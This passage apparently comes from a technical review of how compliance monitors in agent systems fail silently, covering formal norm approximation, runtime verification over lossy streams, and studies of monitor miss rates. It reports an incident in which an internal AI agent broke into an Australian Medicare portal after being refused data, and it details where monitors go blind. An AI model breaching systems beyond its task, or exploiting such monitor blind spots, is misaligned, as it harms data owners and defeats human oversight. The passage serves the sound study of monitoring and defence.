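NERC also notes that, had the operators known, they could have warned neighbouring systems and the regional grid operator, MISO, although no specific procedure required FirstEnergy to warn MISO. Such an obligation would have been easy to write, but it would have had no effect during those 90 minutes because the operators did not know the fact that would have activated it. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force (2004) called above all for mandatory reliability rules with substantial penalties. Penalties give a utility a reason to maintain its alarms, but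 they do not help operators detect that an alarm has failed.

### Who noticed, and what the checks prevented

People discovered about 70% of the silent failures in Wu's study by reading the assistant's output and noticing something odd, such as a digest that seemed shallow. The complexity of the faulty code had little to do with how long a failure went unnoticed. Mistakes in ordinary code usually surfaced at the next run. The failures that lasted for weeks were in areas where no test ran, such as operating-system permissions, the way programs were installed, or the monitoring of the monitors.

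Partway through the study, Wu reviewed the first 15 incidents. The rule checks that existed beforehand could not have fully caught any of them, though they could have given partial warning of two. In 12 cases, no check had ever covered that kind of fault. Wu judged that the checks added afterwards would at least partly block the same kind of fault in future for 13 of the 15 incidents. Wu concludes that such audits are good at stopping repeats but poor at predicting new failures.

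The 0% partly reflects how the incidents were selected. Wu points out that unit tests score close to zero in this collection partly because a fault that a test catches never becomes a silent incident. Likewise, any failure that the rule checks prevented is missing from the 15. The 87% rates how well the new checks cover each kind of fault, not how many repeats they stopped.

Wu acknowledges other limits to the study. It covers one system on one operating system over eight weeks, and its user may have been unusually attentive. Wu classified the incidents with Claude, Anthropic's language model, and without independent annotators. Claude had also helped to build the system and its checks, co-wrote the incident analyses and drafted the paper under Wu's supervision. Readers can check the numbers against the public code repository. The collection can include only failures that somebody eventually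 found, so the longest silent failure may have lasted well over 60 days. The incidents are good evidence of how such failures happen, but the percentages describe only one installation.

A later experiment gives some support to the claim about new kinds of failure. For *Outcome Monitors*, Panthi and Abdelfattah (2026) wrote a program that learns from clean runs what a tool's results normally look like, for example that a certain number is always positive, and flags results that break the pattern. In an audit, it flagged about 80% of planted faults. They then tested it on faults modelled on Wu's five classes. Whoever wrote these faults had not seen what kinds of pattern the program could learn. The program detected only 46% of the faults that fell outside those kinds.

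### Misses by monitors that work

A monitor can also miss violations without having broken. In *Harnessing Embodied Agents*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) tested a supervisory layer for robots in simulation. The layer includes a watcher that follows each action as the robot carries it out. The trials included planted violations, such as excessive force or a person coming too close. The watcher missed 38.7% of the violations overall and detected only 24.8% of those involving human proximity.

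These misses came from the simulation's settings. The chance of detecting a violation depends on a sensitivity value that varies between environments, and Qin and colleagues kept it low in permissive environments to avoid false alarms. When they raised it to the maximum everywhere, the watcher caught 96.4% of violations. The proximity signal is active only in the profile for workspaces that robots share with people. Qin and colleagues say this profile covered roughly a third of the trials, which would mean the watcher caught about three in four proximity violations where the signal was on. However, their set-up draws evenly from four profiles, which would make the share a quarter and mean the watcher caught nearly all of them.

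An organisation that knows its monitor's miss rate can allow for it. If the monitor catches about 61% of violations and reports 61, there were probably around 100. After a silent breakdown, reports fall to zero, and the same calculation gives an estimate of zero violations. An ordinary setting can also cause a silent failure. If somebody loads the simulation profile onto a robot that works among people, the proximity signal stays off while every component works as designed. Qin and colleagues' layer halts all actions by default if it crashes, but loading the wrong profile would not trigger that halt because nothing has crashed.

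The share of correct verdicts is a poor guide to whether a monitor works. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) asked a language model to judge 660 runs by customer-service agents, of which 596 had failed. (They use "silent failure" for an agent that misses its goal without producing an error.) The model called 99% of the runs failures and was right about nine times in ten, but its confidence in each verdict ranked the runs no better than chance. Similarly, if 99 payments in 100 follow norm 1, a broken monitor that always reports "no violations" is right 99% of the time.

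### The Medicare breach of June 2026

For some failures, the public record shows a long silence but does not explain it. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs one such failure from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in Australia's parliament. An internal OpenAI agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of public models, was assigned to research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme.

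| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaches the portal and retrieves public and non-public data |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the breach after a retrospective review |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an address that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, provides for security tip-offs |
| 11 September | Services Australia finds the email in a daily sweep of the inbox, almost 36 hours after it arrived |
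| 15 September | The agency's security team confirms the vulnerability |

According to OpenAI's email, the agent read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI said its review found no evidence of access to patient records.

OpenAI identified the breach up to 54 days after it happened, through a review of what it called "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". Some record of the run must therefore have survived, but OpenAI was late to judge it a breach. This sequence is not evidence that a monitor at OpenAI had broken, or that OpenAI had one in June that should have caught such an action. The delay of almost 36 hours in September is easier to explain, because the alert went to an inbox that staff checked once a day.

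Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese's statement that the investigation would also examine why government systems had failed to detect the breach. His statement confirms that they did not detect it, but gives no cause. The portal may have had no intrusion monitor, or a working one that could not recognise the attack. A monitor may also have failed silently, or raised an alert that nobody opened.

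## What a monitor can and cannot distinguish

Even a working monitor might have missed the Medicare breach, because every monitor receives only part of what happens. If a violation and a lawful action look the same in that part, repairing the monitor won't help it tell them apart. This is a particular problem for sanctioning, because an organisation cannot penalise what it cannot observe. Alechina, Logan and Dastani point out in their survey in Journal of Applied Logics' *Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (2018) that a traffic authority can fine drivers for speeding only if it can observe their speed.

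The same three researchers had earlier worked out which violations even a working monitor cannot detect, and which weaker norm it can enforce instead. With their account, we can also say precisely what a silent failure adds to the problem.

### A monitor as a list of questions

*Norm Approximation for Imperfect Monitors* (Alechina, Dastani and Logan, 2014) describes a monitor by the yes-or-no queries it can run on the current state of the system, such as whether a car is at a certain position. Two states are equivalent for the monitor if every query gets the same answer in both. A history is a sequence of states, and two histories are equivalent if their states are equivalent at every step. The queries therefore sort all possible histories into classes, and the monitor cannot distinguish between two histories in the same class.

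Each norm in this account has a condition that brings it into force, a state that it requires or forbids, and a deadline. An agent breaches an obligation if the deadline arrives before the required state does, and breaches a prohibition if the forbidden state occurs before the deadline. Once in force, a norm stays in force until the agent obeys or breaches it, even if the condition no longer holds. A duty that NPL cancels when the payment record vanishes would therefore stay in force here.

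For a given norm and history, the monitor looks at the whole class to which the history belongs and returns one of three verdicts:

- "violated" if every history in the class breaches the norm;
- "not violated" if no history in the class breaches it;
- "undefined", which corresponds to "unknown", if some histories in the class breach it and others do not.

A monitor is perfect for a norm if no class is mixed, and imperfect otherwise. Suppose the purchasing department's monitor can query a payment's size but not whether it was approved. An approved payment of 15,000 euros and an unapproved one then fall into the same class, so the monitor is imperfect for norm 1. The same monitor would be perfect for a norm that banned all payments above 10,000 euros. Extra queries can split a mixed class but never create one, so they can only reduce the number of undefined cases. If the queries can express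 the norm's condition, its required or forbidden state and its deadline, no mixed class remains.

### The speed camera

Alechina and colleagues illustrate this with a ring road that has a limit of 60 mph between positions 1 and 3. A car passes positions 1, 2 and 3 in order, and its speed at position 2 is 60, 70 or 80 mph. The camera identifies the car's position, but its only query about speed is whether the car is doing "60 or 70". It can therefore detect a speed above 70 but cannot distinguish 60 from 70.

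The designer can write the 60 mph limit as a prohibition on being at position 2 at 70 or 80, or as an obligation to be at position 2 at 60 before reaching position 3. A driver doing 70 breaches the prohibition at position 2, but breaches the obligation only on reaching position 3. With either wording, the camera gets the same readings from a trip at 60 as from a trip at 70, so its verdict on both is "undefined". It can distinguish a trip at 80 from the other two and gives the verdict "violated", but it can never confirm that a driver kept to the limit.

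One remedy is to replace the norm with a weaker one for which the camera is perfect. Call each possible combination of answers a type. Any statement φ that appears in a norm then has two approximations that use only the monitor's queries:

- The inner approximation φ⁻ covers the types that guarantee φ.
- The outer approximation φ⁺ covers the types that are compatible with φ.

With c for the condition and d for the deadline, the weakened norms are:

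- obligation: (c, O(φ), d) becomes (c⁻, O(φ⁺), d⁻)
- prohibition: (c, P(φ), d) becomes (c⁻, P(φ⁻), d⁺)

Every replacement resolves uncertainty in the agent's favour. Both norms come into force only when the condition certainly holds. An agent fulfils the obligation by reaching any state that might be the required one, and it misses the deadline only if that deadline has certainly arrived. The prohibition covers only states that are certainly forbidden, and it ends as soon as the deadline might have arrived.

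At position 2 the camera has two types:

- θ₁: at position 2, doing 60 or 70
- θ₂: at position 2, doing neither 60 nor 70

The obligation requires φ = "at position 2 and at 60". Neither type guarantees this, so φ⁻ is never true. Only θ₁ is compatible with φ, so φ⁺ = θ₁. The paper prints θ₂ here, which contradicts its own definition and would absurdly put drivers doing 60 or 70 in breach but not drivers doing 80. With θ₁, the obligation becomes a duty to pass position 2 at 60 or 70. The prohibition on 70 or 80 shrinks to a prohibition on 80, so both wordings amount to a limit of 70.

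| Speed at position 2 | Under the 60 mph limit | Camera's verdict on the 60 mph limit | Camera's verdict on the weakened norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | Complies | Undefined | Not violated |
| 70 | Violates | Undefined | Not violated |
| 80 | Violates | Violated | Violated |

No driver is fined unfairly, because a driver who breaches the weakened norm must have been doing 80, which also breaches the original norm. Alechina and colleagues define an approximation so that every history that violates the weaker norm also violates the original. Because agents face penalties, the researchers accept missed violations in order to avoid false ones. The driver doing 70 is not fined, because any rule based on the camera's output that fined that driver would also fine the driver doing 60.

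### How good the weakened norm is

The paper's main theorem is that the constructed norm catches every violation caught by any other norm of the same form that uses only the monitor's queries and never condemns a compliant history. In the camera example, a norm that caught more violations would have to catch some trips at 70, and it could do so only by condemning trips at 60.

The theorem requires an approximation to be fair in every environment that fits the known background facts, so the designer cannot rely on a coincidence. Suppose the camera could also recognise red cars, and every red car in the designer's model of the road did 70. In that model, a ban on red cars would catch some speeders without punishing anyone who obeyed the limit. But the ban would be unfair in an environment where somebody drove a red car at 60.

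The result also assumes that the queries are fixed. Alechina and colleagues mention a motorway authority that can buy either a few accurate cameras or many cheap, less accurate ones. The accurate cameras enforce the full limit, but only near each camera, while the cheap ones enforce a looser limit over more of the road. Each option would catch some drivers that the other misses, so the theorem does not rank them, and the authority has to decide which kind of speeding is more important to prevent.

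Agents can also adapt to a weakened norm. Alechina and colleagues say that agents need to know which norms are in force to decide rationally whether to comply. A driver with that knowledge can drive at 70 without risk. In another of their examples, a university requires lecturers to return feedback by a deadline. Software can't easily judge whether feedback is proper, but it can check that a message contains a grade and a minimum amount of text for each component. A lecturer could satisfy the check with a grade and padding. The theorem doesn't establish whether the weakened norm still serves the original purpose, so the designer has to judge that.

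Computing the weakened norm can take a long time, because the method goes through every combination of answers, and 20 queries allow more than a million. Alechina and colleagues show that a fast general method is unlikely to exist, because it would also solve a hard problem in logic called interpolation. Given that A implies B, the task is to find a statement C, in vocabulary common to A and B, such that A implies C and C implies B. Under a standard assumption in cryptography, C is sometimes exponentially long. The designer computes the weakened norm before the system runs. Checking a norm afterwards takes one pass through the history and a single flag for whether the norm is in force.

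### Combining monitors and choosing where to point them

An organisation that cannot accept a weaker norm can try to observe more. According to Alechina and colleagues, Bulling, Dastani and Knobbout (2013) also start from histories that a monitor cannot tell apart, but they keep the norm and study how to combine monitors into an ideal one. For norm 1, a monitor that sees only payments and one that sees only approvals are each imperfect, but together they can decide every case. Bulling and colleagues allow a wider range of norms, written as arbitrary formulas of temporal logic and judged over infinite histories. Alechina and colleagues limit themselves to norms with deadlines and to finite histories, which they consider better suited to checking a system while it runs.

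Criado and Such (2016), in *Selective Norm Monitoring*, object to both remedies because nobody can rewrite a law or a contract to suit a monitor, and extra monitors may be too expensive. They keep the existing norms and monitors, and ask which agents a monitor should watch if it can't watch them all.

The monitor works out which actions each agent could take next and ranks the agents by the share of those actions that are relevant to a norm. For example, users of a shared file system must not open a file that somebody else has open. One user has not logged in and can only start a session, so the monitor assumes that action. Another already has a file open and can only upload, download or close it, none of which the norm forbids. A third could open the file that is already in use, so the monitor watches this user and detects the violation.

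In simulations with up to 100 agents, a monitor that could watch 20% of them caught 26% of violations, compared with 13% when it chose agents at random. When it could watch 80%, it caught 76%, compared with 52% at random. Criado and Such report an average gain of 57% over random choice. In their simulation based on US state laws on patient confidentiality, the average gain was 32%. The simulated agents and doctors chose their actions at random, so the experiments don't show how well the method would work against agents that understood the ranking and saved their violations for times when they ranked low.

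Criado (2018), in *Resource-Bounded Norm Monitoring in Multi-agent Systems*, also addresses the choice of sensors that Krzisch and colleagues' designer faces. In the example, a smart home has three prohibitions: residents must not raise the thermostat, must not lower it, and must not open a window while the air conditioning is on. A window sensor costs 1, an air-conditioning sensor costs 5, and the budget is 5. The window sensor alone cannot show whether any of the three norms has been violated, because opening a window is forbidden only while the air conditioning is on. The air-conditioning sensor fully covers both thermostat norms, so the monitor uses that sensor and misses violations of the window norm.

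Finding the best set of sensors is intractable for large problems, so Criado's method adds sensors one at a time according to how much of the norms they cover. Each additional sensor contributes less as the set grows, which guarantees a coverage score of at least about 32% of the best possible. In small simulations, the method detected 89% of the violations and fulfilments that an optimal set would have detected.

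Criado's monitor also returns "unknown" when it lacks information, but it draws some conclusions from not having observed an action. If a prohibition expires and the monitor has not observed the forbidden action, the verdict is that the agents complied, provided that a deployed sensor covers that action. If an obligation expires and the monitor has not observed the required action, the verdict is a violation, on the same proviso. Criado proves that these verdicts are always correct. The proof assumes that observations are accurate and that

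observed actions = executed actions ∩ actions covered by deployed sensors

Criado's theorem covers known blind spots, but it assumes that a deployed sensor detects every action it covers, so it does not cover sensors that break. Suppose a richer household installs both sensors and the window sensor then fails silently. A resident opens the window while the air conditioning is on and later switches the air conditioning off. The monitor reports that everybody obeyed the window rule. If the rule had instead required residents to close the window, the same fault would have made the monitor report a violation by a resident who had closed it.

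### Adding a variable for whether the monitor works

Alechina and colleagues likewise assume that every query gets a true answer. Their approach can accommodate a silent failure with one more variable, although this extension and the results drawn from it here are not in their paper. Let w be 1 when the monitor works and 0 when it has silently failed. What the organisation receives then depends on both the agents' conduct and w.

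Take norm 1 on a quiet afternoon. Either nobody releases a payment, or one agent releases 40,000 euros without approval.

| Agents' conduct | Record if the monitor works (w = 1) | Record if it has silently failed (w = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| No payment | Empty | Empty |
| 40,000 euros without approval | Shows the payment | Empty |

No rule that decides from the record alone whether to punish the agent can catch every violation and spare every compliant agent, because it has to do the same thing every time the record is empty. Punishing would penalise an innocent agent on an afternoon with no payments and a working monitor, while not punishing would miss the 40,000 euros when the monitor has failed.

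Punishing at random does not help either. If the organisation punishes with probability q whenever the record is empty, it punishes an innocent agent with probability q and misses an unrecorded violation with probability 1 − q. These error rates add up to 1, so reducing one raises the other by the same amount.

This argument rules out solutions that only substitute a more capable program to read the same log. A better rule engine, or a language model asked to look for anything suspicious, would still be reading an empty record.

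*Auditing Emergent LLM-Agent Collaboration through Cooperation—Obligation Coupling* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this argument as a lemma about any property and any way of observing a system. A monitor is sound if it declares the property only where it holds, and complete if it declares the property wherever it holds. If two states produce the same observations and only one of them has the property, no monitor that relies on those observations can be both sound and complete. The result above follows when the property is "nobody has violated norm 1" and the two states are the quiet afternoon with a working monitor and the illicit payment with a failed one. According to the paper, a monitor that decides partly at random also cannot give both guarantees without error.

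They apply the lemma to a different limitation. An auditor who knows only which actions and messages led to which others cannot tell whether an agent's claim to have finished its work rests on evidence, or whether a suitable agent had the job. They propose a fuller record that also lists the open obligations, the agent responsible for each, and the evidence for every change. An auditor can reconstruct the whole process from that record if the system logs every legitimate update and all its effects. If the logger silently dropped updates, this condition would not hold, and the lemma would apply to the fuller record too.

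The argument requires that some compliant conduct would leave the same record as the failure. In a department that makes dozens of payments an hour, an afternoon with no entries is suspicious in itself. But if a faulty filter drops only payments above 10,000 euros, the record looks like that of a department that makes no payments above that amount.

### "Undefined" and "no violation"

The camera on the ring road and the failed payment monitor both miss violations because they cannot tell two histories apart, but they return different verdicts. The monitor in Alechina and colleagues' account returns "undefined" when a class of indistinguishable histories contains both compliant and violating ones. The organisation then knows that a violation may have gone undetected, and can order a manual check, buy another sensor or weaken the norm. A silently failed monitor returns "no violation", so the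 organisation has no reason to take any of these steps.

The false verdict comes from sorting the histories as if w were always 1, which puts an empty record in a class where everybody complied. If w can be 0, that class also contains violations, so the correct verdict under the 2014 definitions is "undefined". The same error occurred in Wu's backup failure, where the diagnostic tools recorded refused access as "normal/empty".

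A designer could therefore make the monitor return "undefined" for every empty record. This would be accurate but of little use. In a department that nearly always complies, managers would see "undefined" almost every day, so they could not tell from it when the feed had stopped.

Weakening the norms to allow for failure is more informative, because it affects prohibitions and obligations differently. Suppose the monitor can answer "yes" only when the event has happened and w is 1. For norm 1, a "yes" still guarantees that an agent made an unapproved payment, so the best fair approximation is "no payment above 10,000 euros without approval while the monitor works". The organisation already enforces this norm without knowing it, and cannot tell when it applied.

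The possibility of silent failure weakens Norm 2 much more. The monitor infers a breach when no filing record has arrived by the deadline, but a compliant agent's record could have been lost, so a missing record doesn't prove a breach. The outer approximation of "the invoice is on file" now includes every type, so no agent can breach the weakened obligation. An organisation that insists on never punishing a compliant agent can still enforce the prohibition in some cases, but it can't enforce the obligation unless something else shows that the feed was working.

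The NPL engine does not insist on this, and so keeps norm 2 enforceable at the cost of an occasional false accusation.

### What the proof leaves open

The proof applies to a rule that uses only a single record. The company could also compare the feed with the bank's statement, which would show the 40,000 euros even if the feed had stopped. In the 2014 terms, the statement adds a query that splits the mixed class. This helps only if the fault that stopped the feed has not also affected the statement. If the payment system supplied both, both could be empty.

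The company could also change what happens when the record is empty. Its payment software might hold every large transfer until the monitor confirms an approval, or the agent might have to prove that it complied. The proof still applies, because compliant agents will sometimes be delayed or blamed when the monitor fails, but these problems make the failure noticeable.

A planted violation can help distinguish compliance from a silent failure. If the finance director plants a harmless violation at two o'clock, a working monitor must report it, so an empty record at five past two means that monitoring has failed. The result applies only to that moment and to the route the planted event took through the system. A planted payment of 12,000 euros would not reveal a filter that drops only payments above 20,000, and a feed that worked at two could still stop at three.

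## Reaching verdicts from incomplete records

Planted violations test a monitor only occasionally. Between tests, it has to determine compliance from a feed that may have lost records. It can still reach many correct verdicts if it can detect where the gaps are, because the missing records often don't affect the result.

The method is to consider every history that could have produced the available records, and to return "unknown" unless all those histories lead to the same verdict. The speed camera's verdicts followed the same rule, but the uncertainty here comes from records that never arrived rather than from the few queries the camera could answer.

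Software that checks running systems often uses three verdicts (satisfied, violated or undecided). The usual version gives a definite verdict when every possible continuation of the events so far would lead to it. This allows for uncertainty about future events but assumes that the monitor has received all the past ones. If a payment record goes missing, the monitor treats the payment as not made.

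### Numbering the messages

Basin, Klaedtke and Zălinescu's *Runtime Verification over Out-of-order Streams* (2019) describes a monitor whose incoming messages may arrive late, out of order or not at all. They introduced the method in *Failure-aware Runtime Verification of Distributed Systems* (2015) and extended it to data values in *Runtime Verification of Temporal Properties over Out-of-order Data Streams* (2017). Monitoring Norm 1 requires data values because the norm depends on the size of a payment and on which approval belongs to it.

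The monitor keeps a timeline that marks gaps in its information. The timeline starts as one gap, an open interval from time zero to infinity. If a message then reports that Alice transferred $99 at time 3.0, the monitor splits the interval into a gap before 3.0, the transfer at 3.0, and a gap after it. If later information shows that nothing happened before 3.0, the monitor deletes the earlier gap.

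The monitor then evaluates the norm using a logic with the values true, false and unknown. Even if B is unknown, "A and B" is false when A is false, and "A or B" is true when A is true. In one of the paper's examples, a bank rule says that a customer who transfers more than $2,000 must not make another transaction for three days. If Alice transfers $5,000 on Monday and $99 on Tuesday, she has broken the rule whatever the missing messages contain. If the monitor has recorded only Monday's transfer, it cannot confirm that she complied until it has closed every gap in the following three days.

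Basin and colleagues prove that filling a gap in the record never overturns an earlier verdict of true or false, so the bank can act on Tuesday's violation at once. A simpler monitor might hold back all messages until it could sort them, which would delay reports of violations it could already prove.

To close a gap, the monitor needs evidence that nothing happened in it. In the paper's experiments, every event carried a sequence number, and the monitor closed the gap between two events if their numbers were consecutive. Suppose the purchasing department's feed works the same way, and the monitor has every message up to 42:

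| Message | Time | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 41 | 10:00 | Agent A releases payment 117, for 2,000 euros |
| 42 | 10:20 | A manager approves payment 118 |
| 43 | | Missing |
| 44 | 11:10 | Agent B releases payment 119, for 15,000 euros |

No message received so far contains an approval for payment 119, but the missing message 43 might, so the verdict on agent B under norm 1 is "unknown". If the later messages arrive without gaps and none contains an invoice for payment 117, the verdict on agent A under norm 2 is also "unknown" when its deadline passes the next morning, because message 43 might contain that invoice. The NPL engine, which treats missing facts as false, would have counted both cases as breaches. If message 43 arrives two days late and contains the invoice for payment 117, both verdicts become definite, because the complete record shows that agent A filed on time and agent B paid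 without approval.

The late arrival does not affect agent A's deadline, because each component stamps its messages with its own clock. This avoids the problem in the NPL version of norm 2, where a late payment record gave the agent extra time to file. Basin and colleagues note that the accuracy of the verdicts depends on the accuracy of those clocks.

Now suppose that the feed stops after message 44. No later message arrives, so the message numbers have no gap. The monitor does not wrongly clear anyone, since the method never closes the interval after the last message. But a monitor with a working feed also has an open interval after its latest message, so the timeline doesn't reveal the fault. Basin and colleagues guarantee that their monitor eventually reports every violation, but only if messages arrive after some finite delay, and a dead feed does not meet that condition.

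The company can still make the fault easier to notice by rewording its reports. Instead of "no violations", the monitor could print "no violations up to 11:10 on Tuesday", using the time of the last message before any gap. A manager who read this on Friday would see that the monitor had confirmed nothing since Tuesday. In a department that makes few payments, the manager would also need a regular heartbeat signal to tell whether the feed had stopped or there had been no payments.

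Numbering also cannot reveal losses that happen before the component assigns the number. If a software update sends some payments straight to the bank, or a filter drops large payments before the numbering step, those payments never receive a number and the remaining messages stay consecutive. If approvals come from a separate system, that system needs its own sequence.

### Losses described in advance

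The gap between messages 42 and 44 shows that exactly one message is missing, but not what it contained. *Optimal Runtime Verification of Finite State Properties over Lossy Event Streams* (Kushwaha, Purandare and Dwyer, 2020) shows how to use such partial information. The paper represents a rule as a machine with a few states, one of which means "violated", and each event moves the machine from one state to another.

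In the paper's main example, a program must not change a list while reading through it, so a change followed by another read is a violation. Suppose the monitor switches off briefly to save computing time and records only that it skipped two events. If the next two events are a change and then a read, the program has broken the rule, whatever the skipped events were.

After a gap, the monitor tracks every state the machine could be in and reports a violation only when "violated" is the only possibility left. Kushwaha and colleagues prove that no monitor with the same information can catch more violations without sometimes reporting one for a compliant program. They also describe a monitor that reports a violation whenever "violated" is among the possible states. It never misses a violation if the actual losses match those it assumes, but it may raise false alarms.

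The cautious design was tested in simulations with 26 rules for Java programs and random sequences of events. With light losses, the monitor processed about 85% of events and caught roughly 60% to 95% of violations in short sequences, depending on the rule. With heavy losses, it processed about 54% of events and caught roughly 15% to 70%. The simulation never dropped the events that start a check, because the monitor cannot follow a case it has not opened. In norm 2, the payment record starts the check, so the results do not show what happens when that record is missing.

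The designer must write a loss model in advance, listing the symbols that can replace missing events and what each may stand for. In the example above, the symbol "2" stands for any two events. If the feed stops without warning, the monitor receives neither events nor replacement symbols, so its list of possible states doesn't change.

Another of their loss models covers events that vanish without leaving a symbol, but the designer must specify which kinds of event can vanish. The company could declare that any payment record may vanish. "Violated" would then be a possible state from the start, and the monitor could report a recorded breach of norm 1 but never confirm that everyone had complied. Adding a variable for whether the monitor works gives the same result.

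Some norms become impossible to check once records can go missing. According to Kushwaha and colleagues, *Monitorability over Unreliable Channels* (Kauffman, Havelund and Fischmeister, 2019) gives an algorithm that determines whether a temporal logic formula remains monitorable when events go missing, repeat, arrive corrupted or change order, but it does not construct a monitor for such a stream. Kushwaha and colleagues themselves test whether some sequence of received events could leave "violated" as the only possible state. A ban on paying a blacklisted supplier passes this test, because one record of such a payment proves a breach. A rule that every third payment needs an audit fails if any payment record can go missing, because the monitor can no longer identify every third payment.

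### Inferring unrecorded actions

Sometimes the records that arrive show what must have happened during a gap. Criado and Such (2015), in *Norm Monitoring under Partial Action Observability*, illustrate this with three robots that move between six offices. A robot must not enter an office that another robot occupies, and cameras cover only some of the corridors.

At the start, robot 1 is in office a, robot 2 in d and robot 3 in e. In the first step, the cameras show robot 1 moving from a to b but do not show the other two. In the second, they show robot 3 leaving a. Robot 3 must therefore have moved from e into a in the first step, which broke the rule because robot 1 was in a when that step began. Robot 2 could have gone only to a or e. Both were occupied when the step began, so robot 2 also broke the rule, although the monitor cannot tell which office it entered.

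Criado and Such simulated buildings with up to 500 offices and 250 robots. The table shows the share of violations the monitor detected with and without this kind of inference.

| Corridors with cameras | Observed moves only | With inference, move known | With inference, exact move unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 11% | 14% | a further 9% |
| 40% | 31% | 40% | a further 12% |
| 60% | 55% | 71% | a further 10% |
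| 80% | 78% | 91% | a further 4% |

These figures come from a fast approximation. An exhaustive search through all combinations of moves gave almost the same results in small buildings, but its running time grows exponentially. Criado and Such also tested random scenarios with many different norms and actions, varying how much the monitor could observe. The approximation performed 74% better on average than a monitor without inference in these tests. In the small scenarios, exhaustive search performed about 18% better on average than the approximation.

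The approach relies on every robot making exactly one move per step. If the cameras show only two moves in a step with three robots, one must be missing. The monitor must account for an action by every agent before it can rule that nobody breached a prohibition or that an agent breached an obligation. If any action is missing, it returns "unknown" unless it has found the prohibited or required action.

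This also limits the damage from a broken camera. The inference tests only whether a move fits the robots' known positions, so it never treats a missing camera report as proof that no robot used the corridor. If a camera fails, the monitor returns "unknown" more often, but it doesn't wrongly clear a robot. Criado's 2018 monitor, by contrast, draws conclusions from missing sensor reports, so a broken sensor can lead it to a wrong conclusion.

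Purchasing agents do not act at fixed intervals, so their monitor cannot count the missing actions in this way, but it can infer some of them from later records. For example, a refund of payment 120 shows that somebody made the payment, even if the payment's own record never arrived. This doesn't help while the whole feed is down, because the later records don't arrive either.

### The evidence that a verdict requires

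Logs from teams of language-model agents often contain plenty of text but lack the record needed to settle a question. In *Where Do Multi-Agent Systems Fail?*, Han (2026) proposes writing a "diagnostic contract" in advance that states what counts as a violation of a rule and which records can establish it. Its three verdicts, "supported", "ruled out" and "unknown", correspond to "violated", "not violated" and "unknown" here.

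One of Han's examples is a team that weighs reports to reach an answer and must count copies of the same news story only once. The log of the step that admits reports can show whether the team did so, provided it covers every report in the decision. The agents' public messages are not enough, because they could be the same whether or not the team followed the rule. A contract for norm 1 would similarly require the payment log, the approval register and some assurance that both were complete for the period.

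Han's contracts follow the principle that "a missing record is not a record of absence". If the system did not log what an agent received, an empty log cannot show that the agent lacked a particular item. A record also counts as evidence only for the operation it describes, so a record that payment 118 was approved does not show that payment 119 was. If records contradict each other, the contract reports an invalid measurement instead of a verdict.

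Under these rules, removing records can make a definite verdict unknown but cannot reverse it. Let W(E) be the set of complete histories that fit the evidence E, and let E′ be the same evidence with some records removed. Every history that fits E also fits E′, because E′ imposes fewer conditions:

W(E) ⊆ W(E′)

If all or none of the histories in W(E′) violate the rule, the same is true of the histories in the smaller set W(E). A definite verdict from E′ must therefore agree with the verdict from E. Han presents this as a direct consequence of the definitions, not as new theory, and uses it to test programs that diagnose failures.

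The evidence includes claims of completeness, such as "this log lists every payment made on Tuesday". The proof requires anyone who removes a record to also withdraw any such claim that the remaining records no longer support. Suppose a complete log shows an unapproved payment of 40,000 euros, and that record disappears. The verdict changes from "violated" to "unknown" if the company withdraws the claim, but to "not violated" if the claim stays. A silent failure has the second effect, because the records stop but everyone continues to treat the log as complete.

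### Correct answers despite broken rules

A company that checks results instead of keeping such records can miss errors in how those results were reached, as one run in Han's experiments shows. Two independent sources supported the answer "Beta" with a weight of two each, while two copies of one news story supported "Delta" with a weight of three each. The admission step wrongly counted both copies, which put Delta ahead six to four. The team still answered "Beta" because the agent that combined the reports detected the duplication and corrected for it.

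To find out how often this happened, Han replayed runs up to the point where a rule applied, then continued each one unchanged, with the rule broken, and with the rule restored. The team still gave the right answer in 43 of 72 runs with a broken admission step. When Han gave the agents more room to finish their answers, the number rose to 58. Breaking any of three other mechanisms, which deliver information, store it and carry out decisions, always led to a wrong result, but Han had designed those tests so that the agents could not recover. The experiments show that a correct result can conceal a violation, but they don't measure how often this happens in real organisations.

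Han then asked a language model to identify the broken mechanism in 288 runs. It succeeded in 26% of runs using public outputs alone and in 63% when it also had internal records. The public outputs showed almost nothing except failed actions. The internal records showed every delivery failure, but the model still could not recognise most faults in admission and storage.

The model still claimed too much when it was given more records. Han gave it sets of records that lacked the decisive evidence, so the only correct verdict was "unknown". With a general prompt, it gave a definite verdict in 576 of 768 cases. A prompt that stated the contracts reduced this to 53 of 533, counting only the cases in which the model returned a usable answer. The model returned no usable answer for about a fifth of all the record sets, so Han's preregistered assessment of the comparison was inconclusive.

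The improvement also carried over only partly to another system. With the contracts in its prompt, the model kept the same verdict in all 287 usable cases when Han removed irrelevant records. On records from Co-STORM, a workflow that other developers built, it did so in only 13 of 28 cases, though it still answered "unknown" in all 28 when the decisive record was missing. The size of the drop is uncertain because the tasks differed between the two systems and the second test covered a single workflow. An organisation that uses a language model to judge compliance should still test it on its own records.

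Existing logs may not contain enough information for any judge to reach a verdict. Han applied the contracts to 156 published traces of multi-agent runs and could not establish a violation in any of them. In 147 traces, every question remained open, and in the other nine, Han could rule out only one narrow kind of delivery failure.

### What to do with "unknown"

An organisation should keep "unknown" as a separate result. A summary that counts only confirmed violations omits unknown cases, much as Wu's report that all rules held omitted the crashed checks. A useful entry would name the norm, the period and the missing evidence, for example "Norm 1, payment 119: unknown, message 43 missing."

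The two designs that Kushwaha and colleagues describe suggest that the company could impose penalties only when every possible history contains a violation, and open an inquiry whenever at least one does. Agent B would then face no penalty while message 43 was missing, but somebody would have to find out whether the approval existed. The company could deal with proven violations without waiting for missing records, since later evidence cannot overturn a definite verdict.

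The inquiry should begin with the evidence that could settle the case. The payment system may still have a copy of message 43. If not, the approval register may show whether payment 119 had an approval, and the bank statement may show whether the missing message was itself a payment. A bank statement showing no such payment would not clear agent B, because payment 119 could still have lacked an approval.

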